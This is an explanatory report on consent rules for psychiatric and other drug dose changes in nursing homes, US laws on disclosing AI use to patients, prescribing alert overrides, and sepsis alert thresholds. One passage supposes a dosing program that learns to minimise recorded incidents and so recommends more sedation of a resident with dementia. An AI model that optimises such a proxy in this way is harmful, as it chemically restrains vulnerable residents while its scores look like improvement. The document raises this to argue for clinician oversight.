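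Nursing home residents have the right to learn the risks, benefits and alternatives of a treatment in advance, to choose the option they prefer and to refuse treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees nursing home inspections, sets these rules in *Resident rights* (2019).

CMS's *State Operations Manual, Appendix PP* (2025) applies this right to dose changes. Since 28 April 2025, inspectors have checked that homes inform the resident, family or representative before starting or increasing a psychiatric drug. The conversation must cover benefits, risks and alternatives, including any boxed warning on an antipsychotic, and the resident may decline. The home must keep proof in the medical record. A signed form is acceptable but not required. If the record contains no proof, inspectors must cite the home for a violation.

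Justice in Aging, a legal advocacy group for older people, explains in *New CMS Nursing Facility Guidance* why a consent rule is easier to enforce than a ban on unnecessary drugs. To show that a drug was unnecessary, an inspector may have to argue with expert witnesses about the resident's illness and behaviour. A missing consent record is much simpler to prove. The group adds that CMS used almost the same wording for medicines in general, so a home must also inform a resident before raising her dose of ramipril.

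A care home can fill in a consent record without having a proper conversation with the resident, so a ticked box doesn't show that the resident understood the risks.

Two other federal rules would affect dosing software. Orders for "as needed" psychiatric drugs expire after 14 days, and a prescriber must examine the resident directly before writing a new one for an antipsychotic. A report from staff is not enough, so a program working from nurses' notes could not renew the order by itself. Homes must also try to reduce psychiatric drugs gradually unless there is a clinical reason not to, and software could remind doctors when a reduction is due.

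### California's written consent rule

Some states require more. Texas nursing homes need written consent for antipsychotics, according to Texas Health and Human Services' *Consent for Antipsychotic and Neuroleptic Medications* (2022). The California Legislature's *Nursing Facility Resident Informed Consent Protection Act of 2023* (2023) is broader. It covers drugs that control behaviour or treat disordered thinking, but excludes antidepressants. Before prescribing a covered drug, the prescriber must personally examine the resident, by video if necessary, and obtain written consent.

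The state published its standard form on 31 December 2025, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Notice of Release of Psychotherapeutic Drug Informed Consent Form* (2025). The prescriber must explain:

- why the resident needs the drug and how serious the illness is
- how often the resident will take it and for how long
- how much improvement to expect with and without it
- side effects, boxed warnings and interactions with other drugs
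- alternatives, including ones that don't involve drugs
- whether the FDA has approved the drug for this purpose
- how staff will watch for side effects and respond to them
- the right to refuse, and to withdraw consent at any time.

The California Department of Public Health's draft *Consent Form for Psychotherapeutic Drug Use* (2025) has a space for a dosage range. The range matters because of an older state law, the California Legislature's *Health and Safety Code section 1418.9*, under which a doctor needs a resident's consent to increase an antipsychotic only if the new dose exceeds the range in the earlier consent. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* applies the same approach to psychiatric drugs more widely. Homes need new consent if the dose exceeds the range or the circumstances have materially changed, but not for a reduction. The 2023 law also requires a written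 notice every six months that lists recommended dose changes and reminds the resident of the right to withdraw consent.

California therefore already has a form of standing consent, in which a patient agrees once to any dose within stated limits. Suppose a man agrees that his mother, who has dementia, may take between 0.25 and 1 mg of the antipsychotic risperidone a day. Under state law, the doctor could raise her dose from 0.5 to 0.75 mg without asking him again if her circumstances were unchanged. Federal inspectors would still want proof that somebody had informed her or her family before the increase. The nursing home might argue that the first conversation was enough, but calling him before the increase would be legally safer.

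The FAQ also describes two limits on delegation. Whoever orders the drug must obtain the consent, so a doctor cannot have a nurse get the form signed and then sign it without talking to the resident or representative. Homes also may not use "standing orders", which apply without an order for a specific patient. A doctor could still set dose limits for one resident, but could not approve a single dosing program for everyone in the building.

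### Residents who cannot decide, and emergencies

Under the federal rules, a resident whom no court has declared incompetent can choose a representative and keeps any rights not given to that representative. State law determines who else may act for the resident. A court-appointed representative can make only the decisions the court has allowed and must consider the resident's wishes.

In California, the representative can be a guardian, a person named in an advance directive, a spouse or partner, another family member or someone the resident has chosen. The state has a separate procedure for residents who lack capacity and have nobody to act for them. If the home can't get a signature, a nurse can confirm consent with the resident or representative, for instance by phone, and record who gave it and when.

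California lets staff treat a resident without consent in an emergency. The problem must be unanticipated, getting consent in time must be impracticable, and immediate action must be necessary to save life, prevent serious injury or relieve severe pain. If a resident is attacking another, the exception might justify one dose of a sedating drug, but not a higher daily dose from the next morning, because by then staff could call the family. A program that labelled all agitation as urgent could make the exception routine, so a person at the bedside should decide whether there is an emergency.

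### How well homes comply

The evidence on compliance is discouraging. In interviews for Human Rights Watch's *Why Are Nursing Homes Drugging Dementia Patients Without Their Consent* (2018), residents and relatives said homes had given drugs without their knowledge or over their objections. Some staff did not know that their home had a consent policy. In government data from 2014 to mid-2017, Human Rights Watch also found that inspectors had classed 97% of antipsychotic violations as causing "no actual harm". Because fines depend on the level of harm, homes almost never paid them. California's 2023 law addresses this by presuming harm when a prescriber leaves out certain required information, unless the home can show otherwise.

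Violations have continued since CMS issued new guidance. Inspectors cited a nursing home in Gallup, New Mexico, in December 2025 (*Failure to Obtain Informed Consent for Psychotropic Medication*) and one in Lancaster, California, a month later, where a resident was taking the antipsychotic quetiapine without valid consent (*Failure to Monitor Antipsychotic Side Effects and Obtain Valid Informed Consent*). Government investigators reviewed 40 inspections and found that some homes had given antipsychotics to manage residents' behaviour for the benefit of staff (*HHS watchdog flags antipsychotic misuse in nursing homes*, Becker's Behavioral Health). Some homes had also added false diagnoses of schizophrenia, which kept those residents out of a public quality score.

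The problem also occurs outside the United States. *Chemical restraint as behavioural euthanasia* examined seven cases from an Australian public inquiry. In four of them, homes had given drugs without the family's knowledge and consent.

Investigators chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often homes raise a dose without consent. An auditor could find out by taking a random sample of dose increases, checking whether consent came before the first higher dose, and asking families what they remember being told.

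Rules aimed at one type of drug can also lead nursing homes to use another more. According to Justice in Aging's *Why Too Many Psychotropic Medications in Nursing Facilities*, the share of residents on antipsychotics fell from 31% to 22% between 2011 and 2019, while the share on anticonvulsants rose from 28% to 40%. CMS now applies its psychiatric drug rules to an anticonvulsant if a home appears to be using it as a substitute.

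### What patients must hear about AI

The nursing home rules concern the drug, whoever or whatever chose the dose. California and Texas have separate laws on telling patients about AI.

California's AB 3030, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services*, covers messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written or spoken. Texas has two laws, Senate Bill (SB) 1188 and House Bill (HB) 149. The table compares all three.

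| Law | When the patient must hear about AI | Main exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | When generative AI produces a message about the patient's health. The message must also explain how to reach a person | Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, and messages about appointments or bills |
| Texas SB 1188 | When a practitioner uses AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from the patient's record | Sets no deadline or format |
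| Texas HB 149 | By the day the service or treatment first begins, in plain language | In an emergency, the notice can come later, as soon as reasonably possible |

Suppose a program recommends 10 mg of ramipril, the doctor approves it, and a language model writes the message to the patient. California's AB 3030 requires the clinic to include a disclaimer if it sends the message unread, but not if a nurse reviews it first. The law doesn't require the clinic to disclose that AI recommended the dose. Texas's *S.B. No. 1188* requires the doctor to disclose the AI's role, even if the doctor checked the recommendation carefully.

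A law firm and a medical association differ on how far HB 149 reaches. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* describes a law that could affect virtually any AI system used in care. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes a duty that applies when the patient "interacts with" AI. Under the second reading, a chatbot that asks about dizziness would require a notice, but a program that only advises the doctor might not.

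SB 1188 allows fines of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a deliberate one, and $250,000 if the violator knowingly used health information for financial gain. California's medical boards have authority over doctors who break AB 3030, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024).

None of the three laws requires the patient's consent to the AI or gives patients a right to refuse it.

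### Whether a notice gives patients a choice

The argument for telling patients about AI use rests on ordinary consent law, under which a doctor should disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know before deciding. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, cite surveys suggesting that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it. They propose basing the duty to tell patients on how likely an AI error is to cause physical harm and whether patients could act on the information.

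In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen concluded that, under existing law, US doctors would generally not be liable for failing to tell patients that AI helped them reach a recommendation. He saw a stronger case for liability if the patient asks, if the system is especially opaque, if it has an outsized role in the decision, or if the clinic uses it to save money rather than improve care. Software that changes doses within preset limits has an outsized role, because no clinician decides on the individual dose.

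Surveys show that patients want to know when AI is used in their care. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 US adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations. In another survey that Mello and colleagues cite, 63% felt strongly that they would want to be notified. However, in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence-Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found that people rated replies a little lower when told that AI had written them, although most were satisfied either way. These surveys did not ask about particular dose changes, and attitudes may have shifted because many more people now use AI themselves.

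Critics reply that notices add paperwork without giving patients a real choice. Doctors already use calculators, guidelines and laboratory software without mentioning them. If every program needed a notice, patients would stop reading the notices, much as clinicians stop reading frequent alerts. According to Hendershot Cowart's *New Texas Laws Require AI Disclosure in Healthcare*, a Texas clinic can give the HB 149 notice through a web link. Few patients are likely to open the link, and those who do may find that the clinic has no other way to adjust their dose.

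This is a good objection to a general notice that a clinic "uses AI", but a more specific notice can help. If the ramipril patient learns that a program based the new dose on last week's home readings, she might mention that she had borrowed her neighbour's cuff. The notice would then prevent an error that neither the program nor the doctor could detect.

A right to refuse AI means little unless the clinic offers an alternative. Utah's renewal patients can ask for a human doctor, and Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions made solely by software, but an American clinic elsewhere may have no duty to offer an alternative. The clinic could still tell the ramipril patient that a program suggested 10 mg, that her doctor checked it, and that she can wait six weeks for an appointment if she prefers. She would know that refusing the AI probably means six more weeks of high blood pressure. Clinics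 do not have to let patients opt out of every program, since software that checks prescriptions for dangerous interactions protects patients and barely limits their freedom.

### Three ways to ask for consent

Software that frequently changes doses could ask for consent each time, get consent in advance for changes within set limits, or notify the patient and proceed unless she objects. The best choice depends on how often the dose changes, how much harm a change can do, and whether the patient can object.

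| Dose change | Consent each time | Standing consent within limits | Notice with a right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump, every five minutes | Impossible | Best choice | Useful only for new settings |
| Blood pressure drug, reviewed weekly | Workable, with some delay | Best choice, if she confirms each new dose | Risky if she misses the message |
| Antipsychotic increase in dementia | Best choice | Acceptable only within a narrow range | Unsafe |

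An insulin pump that asked before each of its 288 daily changes would take up 48 minutes a day at ten seconds an answer and wake the user throughout the night, so standing consent suits it well. The user should know the glucose target, the limits on automatic doses, how to return to manual control and what the pump can't detect, such as a dislodged tube. The clinic should ask for consent again if a software update lowers the target or lets the pump give larger corrections. The clinic should also tell the user about any new setting before it takes effect, because someone who knows that her correction factor is 50 may notice if her clinician enters 25 by mistake.

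Weekly blood pressure reviews leave time to ask the patient before changing a dose, and most reviews won't lead to a change because the drug takes weeks to work fully. If the program proposes four changes and the patient takes three days to answer each time, the waits delay her treatment by 12 days. Standing consent removes most of that delay. The ramipril patient could agree to a plan in advance, as patients did in the TASMINH2 trial. Her consent would end early if her kidney function worsened or she had a fall.

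The patient should still confirm each new dose before taking it. If the clinic treated silence as agreement, new tablets might arrive while she was on holiday and hadn't read the message. When she confirms, the program can ask whether she feels dizzy or has started taking ibuprofen. If her dose needs an urgent reduction because her potassium is dangerously high, the clinic should instead call her at once, and she can decide on the phone whether to follow the advice.

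A notice with a right to refuse would protect the woman taking risperidone least. She may be unable to read it, remember it or object, and a higher dose could make her too drowsy to object to the next increase. Staff may also find a quiet resident easier to look after, so her silence is poor evidence that the dose suits her.

Software could make this worse. If nurses record fewer incidents when she is sedated, a program that learns to minimise recorded incidents will tend to recommend higher doses. CMS treats drugs that sedate residents for the convenience of staff as chemical restraints, but the program would score the sedation as an improvement. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026) calls for human oversight of higher-risk prescribing decisions, and prescribing an antipsychotic to someone with dementia is clearly higher-risk. A clinician should examine her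 before any increase. If she can't make the decision, someone should then ask her son for consent, even if the new dose is within the range he accepted.

Consent conversations would take little time. If 22 residents of a 100-bed home took antipsychotics, in line with the 2019 figure, and each had two proposed increases a year, the 44 calls, at 15 minutes each, would take 11 hours a year. If a resident's family member doesn't answer, the dose can stay where it is, because outside an emergency an increase can almost always wait a day.

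## Warnings at the moment of prescribing: overrides and blocked orders

Once a doctor and patient have agreed on a dose, the doctor enters the order and the prescribing software checks it. This reverses the roles in the insulin and sepsis experiments, where doctors checked the software's doses. Hospitals have used software to check orders for decades, so there is plenty of evidence on what happens when software flags a busy clinician's order.

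### What triggers a warning

Suppose the ramipril patient's doctor orders the new 10 mg tablets. Most systems compare the order with stored lists and limits:

- A dose warning fires if the daily total exceeds the maximum in a drug database. At the Boston hospital in Wong, Rehr and colleagues' *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (2018), it fired at 5% above the maximum, which took account of weight and kidney function.
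- An allergy warning fires if her record lists a reaction to ramipril or a related drug, even if the "reaction" was only a cough.
- A kidney warning fires if her latest kidney test is below the limit for the drug or the dose.
- An interaction warning fires if she already takes a drug that the database pairs with ramipril, such as spironolactone, which also raises potassium.

Some systems use other laboratory results. Davis (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, describes one that warned doctors about five kinds of harm, including high potassium and kidney damage. The doctor could proceed, change the order, cancel it or request another blood test.

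The lists contain mistakes. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists checked 647 warnings, nearly all of them high-severity, and found the content of 17.3% wrong or unsupported by evidence. Twenty-eight of these warned about combining a drug that can raise potassium, such as ramipril, with a product containing too little potassium to be harmful, such as a laxative.

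### Notices, pop-ups and hard stops

A passive notice appears on the screen without interrupting the doctor. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* describes a system that shows a red, orange or blue message under the prescription line and removes it if the doctor corrects the order. An interruptive warning, usually a pop-up, makes the doctor respond but lets them dismiss it, sometimes after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order. In a "near hard stop", the doctor can get past the block only by taking an extra step, such as phoning a pharmacist.

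One hospital's review system used three levels that roughly match these forms. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives the share of flagged prescriptions that each level intercepted:

| Level | Prescriptions flagged | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |

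The hospital used each warning level for different kinds of problem, so the form of the warning explains only part of the gap in response rates. Still, passive notices seem to be a poor way to prevent dangerous doses, since only 1% got a response.

### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

In the most recent pooled estimate, clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug interaction warnings (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7% (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, 2025). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), an earlier review of 23 studies, covered more types of warning and found a similar range, from 46.2% to 96.2%.

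Many of these overrides are correct. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study of 157,483 warnings on about two million orders, in which experts judged 53% of the overrides appropriate. Poly and colleagues break down that study's results by type of warning, including these four:

| Reason for the warning | Warnings overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
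|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings almost equally often, but they were usually right about the allergies and usually wrong about the kidneys.

Other kidney warnings have been less reliable. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a newer commercial system issued 37,100 warnings in 2017 and 2018 to change a dose because of kidney function. Doctors overrode every one, according to EHRIntelligence. Reviewers found 12.5% of the warnings appropriate and 90.5% of the overrides justified. If those shares hold for all the warnings, doctors were wrong to override about 3,500 of them, and the software did little to help them identify which ones.

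Doctors still override many warnings after the unimportant ones have been removed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction warnings at primary care practices that had already done this, and doctors accepted 40%. Reviewers then judged 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most often and found 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

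The Boston intensive care study by Wong and colleagues is the most detailed on dose warnings. Doctors overrode 93.0% of 1,525 high-dose warnings, and reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. The most common trigger was an insulin infusion, and reviewers judged all 262 of those overrides appropriate. But doctors also overrode warnings about 15 apparent entry errors, such as an extra zero at the end of a dose.

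Only 20 of the 159 inappropriate overrides led to a patient receiving the drug, perhaps because pharmacists, nurses or the doctors themselves caught the rest. One of those 20 patients became confused, possibly as a side effect of an antibiotic whose dose had not been reduced for the patient's kidney injury. Wong and colleagues report 5.0 harmful events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, but the first figure is based on that one patient.

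Evidence that drug interaction warnings protect patients is weak. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. The warnings modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval is consistent with either a useful benefit or a moderate harm.

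A study of five Australian hospitals, two of which introduced interaction warnings with their electronic records, suggests one reason. Only 200 of 37,229 potential interactions (0.5%) harmed a patient, according to *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*. Melissa Baysari, who led the research, told Australian Pharmacist that the warnings had no effect on harm (*Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*). Her team had struggled to find hospitals willing to leave the warnings off, because everyone assumed they worked.

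### Why attention falls

Alert fatigue could arise because clinicians receive too many warnings at once to sort the useful from the useless, or because they stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

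The clearest results concern reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and diabetes tests. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The total number of visits made no difference, so the volume and repetition of reminders seem to matter more than how busy the clinician is. However, the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who receive more reminders may differ in other ways.

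Drug warnings showed a similar pattern, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance could not fall much further. Nurse practitioners accepted these warnings about four times as often as doctors did.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians tired of a new reminder over time, but they cite another study in which responses to a prompt about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. More specific warnings may hold attention better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients who clear these drugs slowly because of their genes. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of these warnings each year from 2020 to 2024.

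### The warfarin trial

A hospital whose clinicians dismiss pop-up warnings can make the warnings harder to dismiss. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of this approach at two Philadelphia hospitals, which their team published in 2010.

The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned doctors who ordered the two drugs together, but some doctors went ahead anyway. The new warning worked as follows:

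1. A clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once.
2. The software blocked the order and displayed a message that prohibited the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.
3. A clinician who wanted warfarin could stop the antibiotic, and the warfarin order would then go through.
4. A clinician who wanted both drugs had to phone the pharmacist or record that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used the second route for only seven warnings.

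The researchers randomly assigned clinicians, nearly all of them trainee doctors, to the block or to the usual phone call, and included 1,971 of them in the analysis. The university's ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to deny the control group a warning that seemed certain to work. It allowed the trial on condition that the researchers check for harm every month.

The block made clinicians much less likely to reorder the drug within ten minutes, the study's measure of a successful response. They responded successfully to 57.2% of 194 warnings in the blocked group, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the control group, where the software only recorded when a warning would have fired. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end.

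The monthly checks found four patients whose treatment the block had disrupted:

- One received the antibiotic three days late.
- One, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection.
- One received warfarin a day late.
- One received warfarin three days late.

The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The ethics board still judged the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, six months into a planned seven. Strom told HealthExec in *AIM Feature* that this was the opposite of what the board had expected.

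The trial did not measure bleeding, so nobody knows whether the block did more good than harm. The 194 warnings concerned 52 patients, so the block could have kept at most 13 patients off the combination for each one whose treatment it disrupted. That would be worthwhile if several of those 13 would otherwise have bled badly, but not if doctors could have prevented the bleeding with a lower warfarin dose and more frequent blood tests.

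The trial's measure of success was also flawed, because the researchers counted a success if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. They would therefore have counted a harmful delay as a success when a doctor gave up on a drug the patient needed.

The harm came from blocked orders that nobody resolved. A doctor can click past a pop-up and the order continues, but if a block stops the order and the doctor is called away, the patient goes without the drug. Approval steps for AI-proposed doses carry the same risk, particularly when the patient is waiting for a first dose. Hospitals should therefore reserve hard stops for orders that are almost never right, such as methotrexate prescribed daily instead of weekly for arthritis. Each block should also alert a pharmacist, who must resolve the case by a deadline, including at night.

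Involving a pharmacist may not reduce overrides much. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors needed a password from a pharmacist to override a warning. They still overrode 65.3% of the warnings, but only after a pharmacist had explained the danger and discussed it with them.

### Fewer and better-aimed warnings

The simplest remedy is to switch off warnings that are almost always wrong. In the Boston intensive care units, 429 of the overridden dose warnings (30%) were for continuous infusions, and doctors were right to override all but three of them. Removing these warnings would have carried little apparent risk.

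A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested software that warned only about drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. This is better evidence than a fall in overrides because it is based on the drugs patients received.

Hospitals often hesitate to remove warnings because they fear blame if a patient is then harmed. Malone (2023) proposed filtering drug interaction warnings by each patient's circumstances, and lists perceived liability among the obstacles to doing so. Baysari argues that leaving every warning active unfairly shifts the blame to clinicians, who must find the one that matters among many irrelevant ones.

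Warnings can also be tailored to the patient's history. In the painkiller study, clinicians accepted 96% of the genetic warnings when the patient had no earlier prescription for such a drug, and 40% when there was one. Some of the overrides for patients with an earlier prescription may have been sensible, since the patient had apparently tolerated the drug, while others may have been habit. A better warning for repeat prescriptions might prompt clinicians to check for stomach bleeding and review kidney tests instead of repeating the genetic result.

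Sending warnings to the right person may also help. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a 2019 review, examined ranking warnings by risk, offering shortcuts for common corrections, requiring reasons for overrides, and giving pharmacists and prescribers different warnings. Only the last appeared to increase prescribers' acceptance of warnings.

### Filtering with machine learning and language models

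Machine learning can look for orders that are unusual for a patient instead of checking every order against fixed lists. MedAware, a commercial system, flags unusual doses, overlapping drugs and drugs that don't match the diagnosis. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports on its use at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer warnings than the hospital's older rules. Its warnings were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes.

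These ratios seem to be per warning, and if so they don't show a large loss of relevant warnings. Suppose the old rules produced 10,000 warnings, 1,000 of them relevant. MedAware would produce 100, 50 of them relevant, so doctors would no longer see at least 950 relevant warnings. Many of those might have been minor, but someone would have to check that none concerned a dangerous order.

MedAware also finds errors that rules miss. At two Boston medical centres, it generated 10,668 warnings, 68.2% of which the existing system would not have generated. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of MedAware's warnings clinically valid. The two approaches therefore catch largely different problems, and a hospital would be safer keeping a short list of fixed rules for the worst errors than replacing all its rules.

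*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a 2025 study of a similar system called MedGuard, reports that 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions (about 10,000) triggered warnings, and that doctors accepted 56.55% of those warnings. That acceptance rate is far higher than usual for drug warnings, but it can mislead. Accepting a warning could mean adding a missing diagnosis to the record, in which case the prescription may have been right all along.

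Language models could in principle read the notes and work out whether a warning matters for this patient. So far they have tended to add warnings or miss dangers:

- In intensive care, ChatGPT-5 flagged significantly more interactions than a standard rule-based checker, with lower specificity, according to *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (2026). The checker is not always right either, so some of the extra warnings may have been valid.
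- *RxSafeBench* (2025) tested models on 2,443 simulated consultations. They struggled most when a risk was implied, as it might be if a patient mentioned "water tablets" without naming the drug.
- GPT-4 missed several clinically significant interactions in simulated cases, according to *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (2025), which recommends that a clinician review every flagged problem.

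Newer models probably miss fewer problems, but a model that silently removes warnings needs stronger evidence than one that adds them, because nobody sees the warnings it removes by mistake.

Some filters learn from each prescriber's past responses. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that single-site studies have shown this approach to be feasible. However, a filter trained on the outpatient data above would learn to hide both allergy and kidney warnings, because doctors overrode each about 78% of the time, even though most of the kidney overrides were mistakes.

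Training a filter on facts about the patient is safer. HELIOT, a prototype for allergy warnings, uses descriptions of the earlier reaction and whether the patient has since tolerated the drug. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) reports that HELIOT did better than conventional rules, but only on synthetic patients.

### What to measure instead of overrides

A hospital can lower its override rate without making patients safer if it blocks orders, as in Philadelphia, or if its doctors follow bad warnings. Of the 647 warnings the pharmacists checked, 22 advised against low-dose aspirin in patients with reduced kidney function, and the pharmacists judged that advice wrong. A doctor who stopped the aspirin would have lowered the override rate but might have raised the patient's risk of a heart attack.

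An override can also be the start of good care. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a warning that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 59.6% of 1,243 cases, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If the ramipril patient had used the wrong cuff, repeating the measurement would have been the best response. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may also override an interaction warning and then order a heart tracing because of it.

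Asking clinicians whether they feel fatigued is not enough either. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that staff didn't rely on their system's warnings, "so there's no fatigue involved".

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, propose that alert fatigue is better measured as a significant and sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after allowing for other causes. They have not yet tested this measure. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, only one defined how to measure alert fatigue, and three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

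To use this measure, pharmacists would review a random sample of warnings each month, including accepted ones, and judge both the warning and the response. For hard stops, the hospital should also record how long each patient waited for a suitable drug. Patient harm matters most, but only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes.

None of this would reveal dangerous orders that triggered no warning. To check for those, a hospital can plant known errors, such as a tenfold overdose, in a test copy of its system and count how many the system flags. Before switching on a new filter, the hospital can run it in shadow mode and have pharmacists review a random sample of the warnings it would have hidden. Even if they found no dangerous orders in a sample of 300, as many as 1% of the hidden warnings could still be for dangerous orders.

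## Sepsis alerts: sensitivity against workload

A sepsis alert has to fire before the doctor has ordered anything, unlike a prescribing warning, which checks an order the doctor has already entered. Early sepsis can look like an ordinary infection, so the software looks for patients whose breathing, blood pressure or blood tests suggest something worse. If staff agree with an alert, they take blood cultures, start antibiotics and often give fluids. These alerts influence who gets treatment and when it starts, whereas the AI Clinician recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients who already had sepsis.

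*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. False alarms also do harm, because they take staff away from other patients and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

### How a score becomes an alert

Most sepsis software combines a patient's measurements into a risk score and recalculates it as new results arrive. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software sends an alert when the score reaches it. The table compares two thresholds for a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have sepsis.

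| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 75% |
| Sepsis cases found | 32 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| False alarms | 96 of 960 | 240 of 960 |
| Total alerts | 128 | 276 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 13% |

At the higher threshold, three-quarters of the alerts are false despite a specificity of 90%, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 24 to one. On a ward where 10 in every 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same software would send 107 alerts per 1,000 patients, and only 8 would be correct.

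The lower threshold finds four more cases and produces 148 more alerts. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, that is about 25 hours of extra work, or just over six hours for each extra case. Of the additional alerts, 2.7% are correct, compared with an average of 13% for all alerts at that threshold. A hospital that looks only at the average will underestimate the work needed to find the last few cases.

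Better models reduce this trade-off but don't remove it. On intensive care records, a research model called *SepsisLens* (2026) had a false-alarm rate of 6.8% when it had to find at least 90% of cases, and 10.0% when it had to find at least 95%.

### Weighing a missed case against a false alarm

The lower threshold prevents four missed cases but adds 144 false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed case does more than 36 times as much harm as a false alarm. The table shows the total harm at each threshold for three possible ratios, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm.

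| Harm of one missed case | Total harm, higher threshold | Total harm, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 256 | 320 |
| 50 | 496 | 440 |
| 100 | 896 | 640 |

The same reasoning gives a rule for each patient. Let *p* be the patient's probability of sepsis, *M* the harm of a missed case and *F* the harm of a false alarm. An alert is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, so *p* must be above *F* / (*M* + *F*). If a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should alert staff at any risk above about 2%. The rule works only if the score is a true probability, so a hospital must first check what share of its patients with a given score have sepsis.

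Estimating *M* is difficult because doctors find many cases without the software. A missed alert does harm only if it delays treatment. If doctors had already started treating two of the four extra patients, the lower threshold would help only the other two. A missed case would then have to be 72 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the lower threshold.

Staff time can also change which threshold is better. Suppose nurses can check only 150 alerts. At the higher threshold, they can check all 128 and find 32 cases. At the lower threshold, they can check just over half of the 276 alerts and would find about 20 cases if they checked them in no particular order. The more sensitive setting would find fewer patients unless the nurses started with the highest scores.

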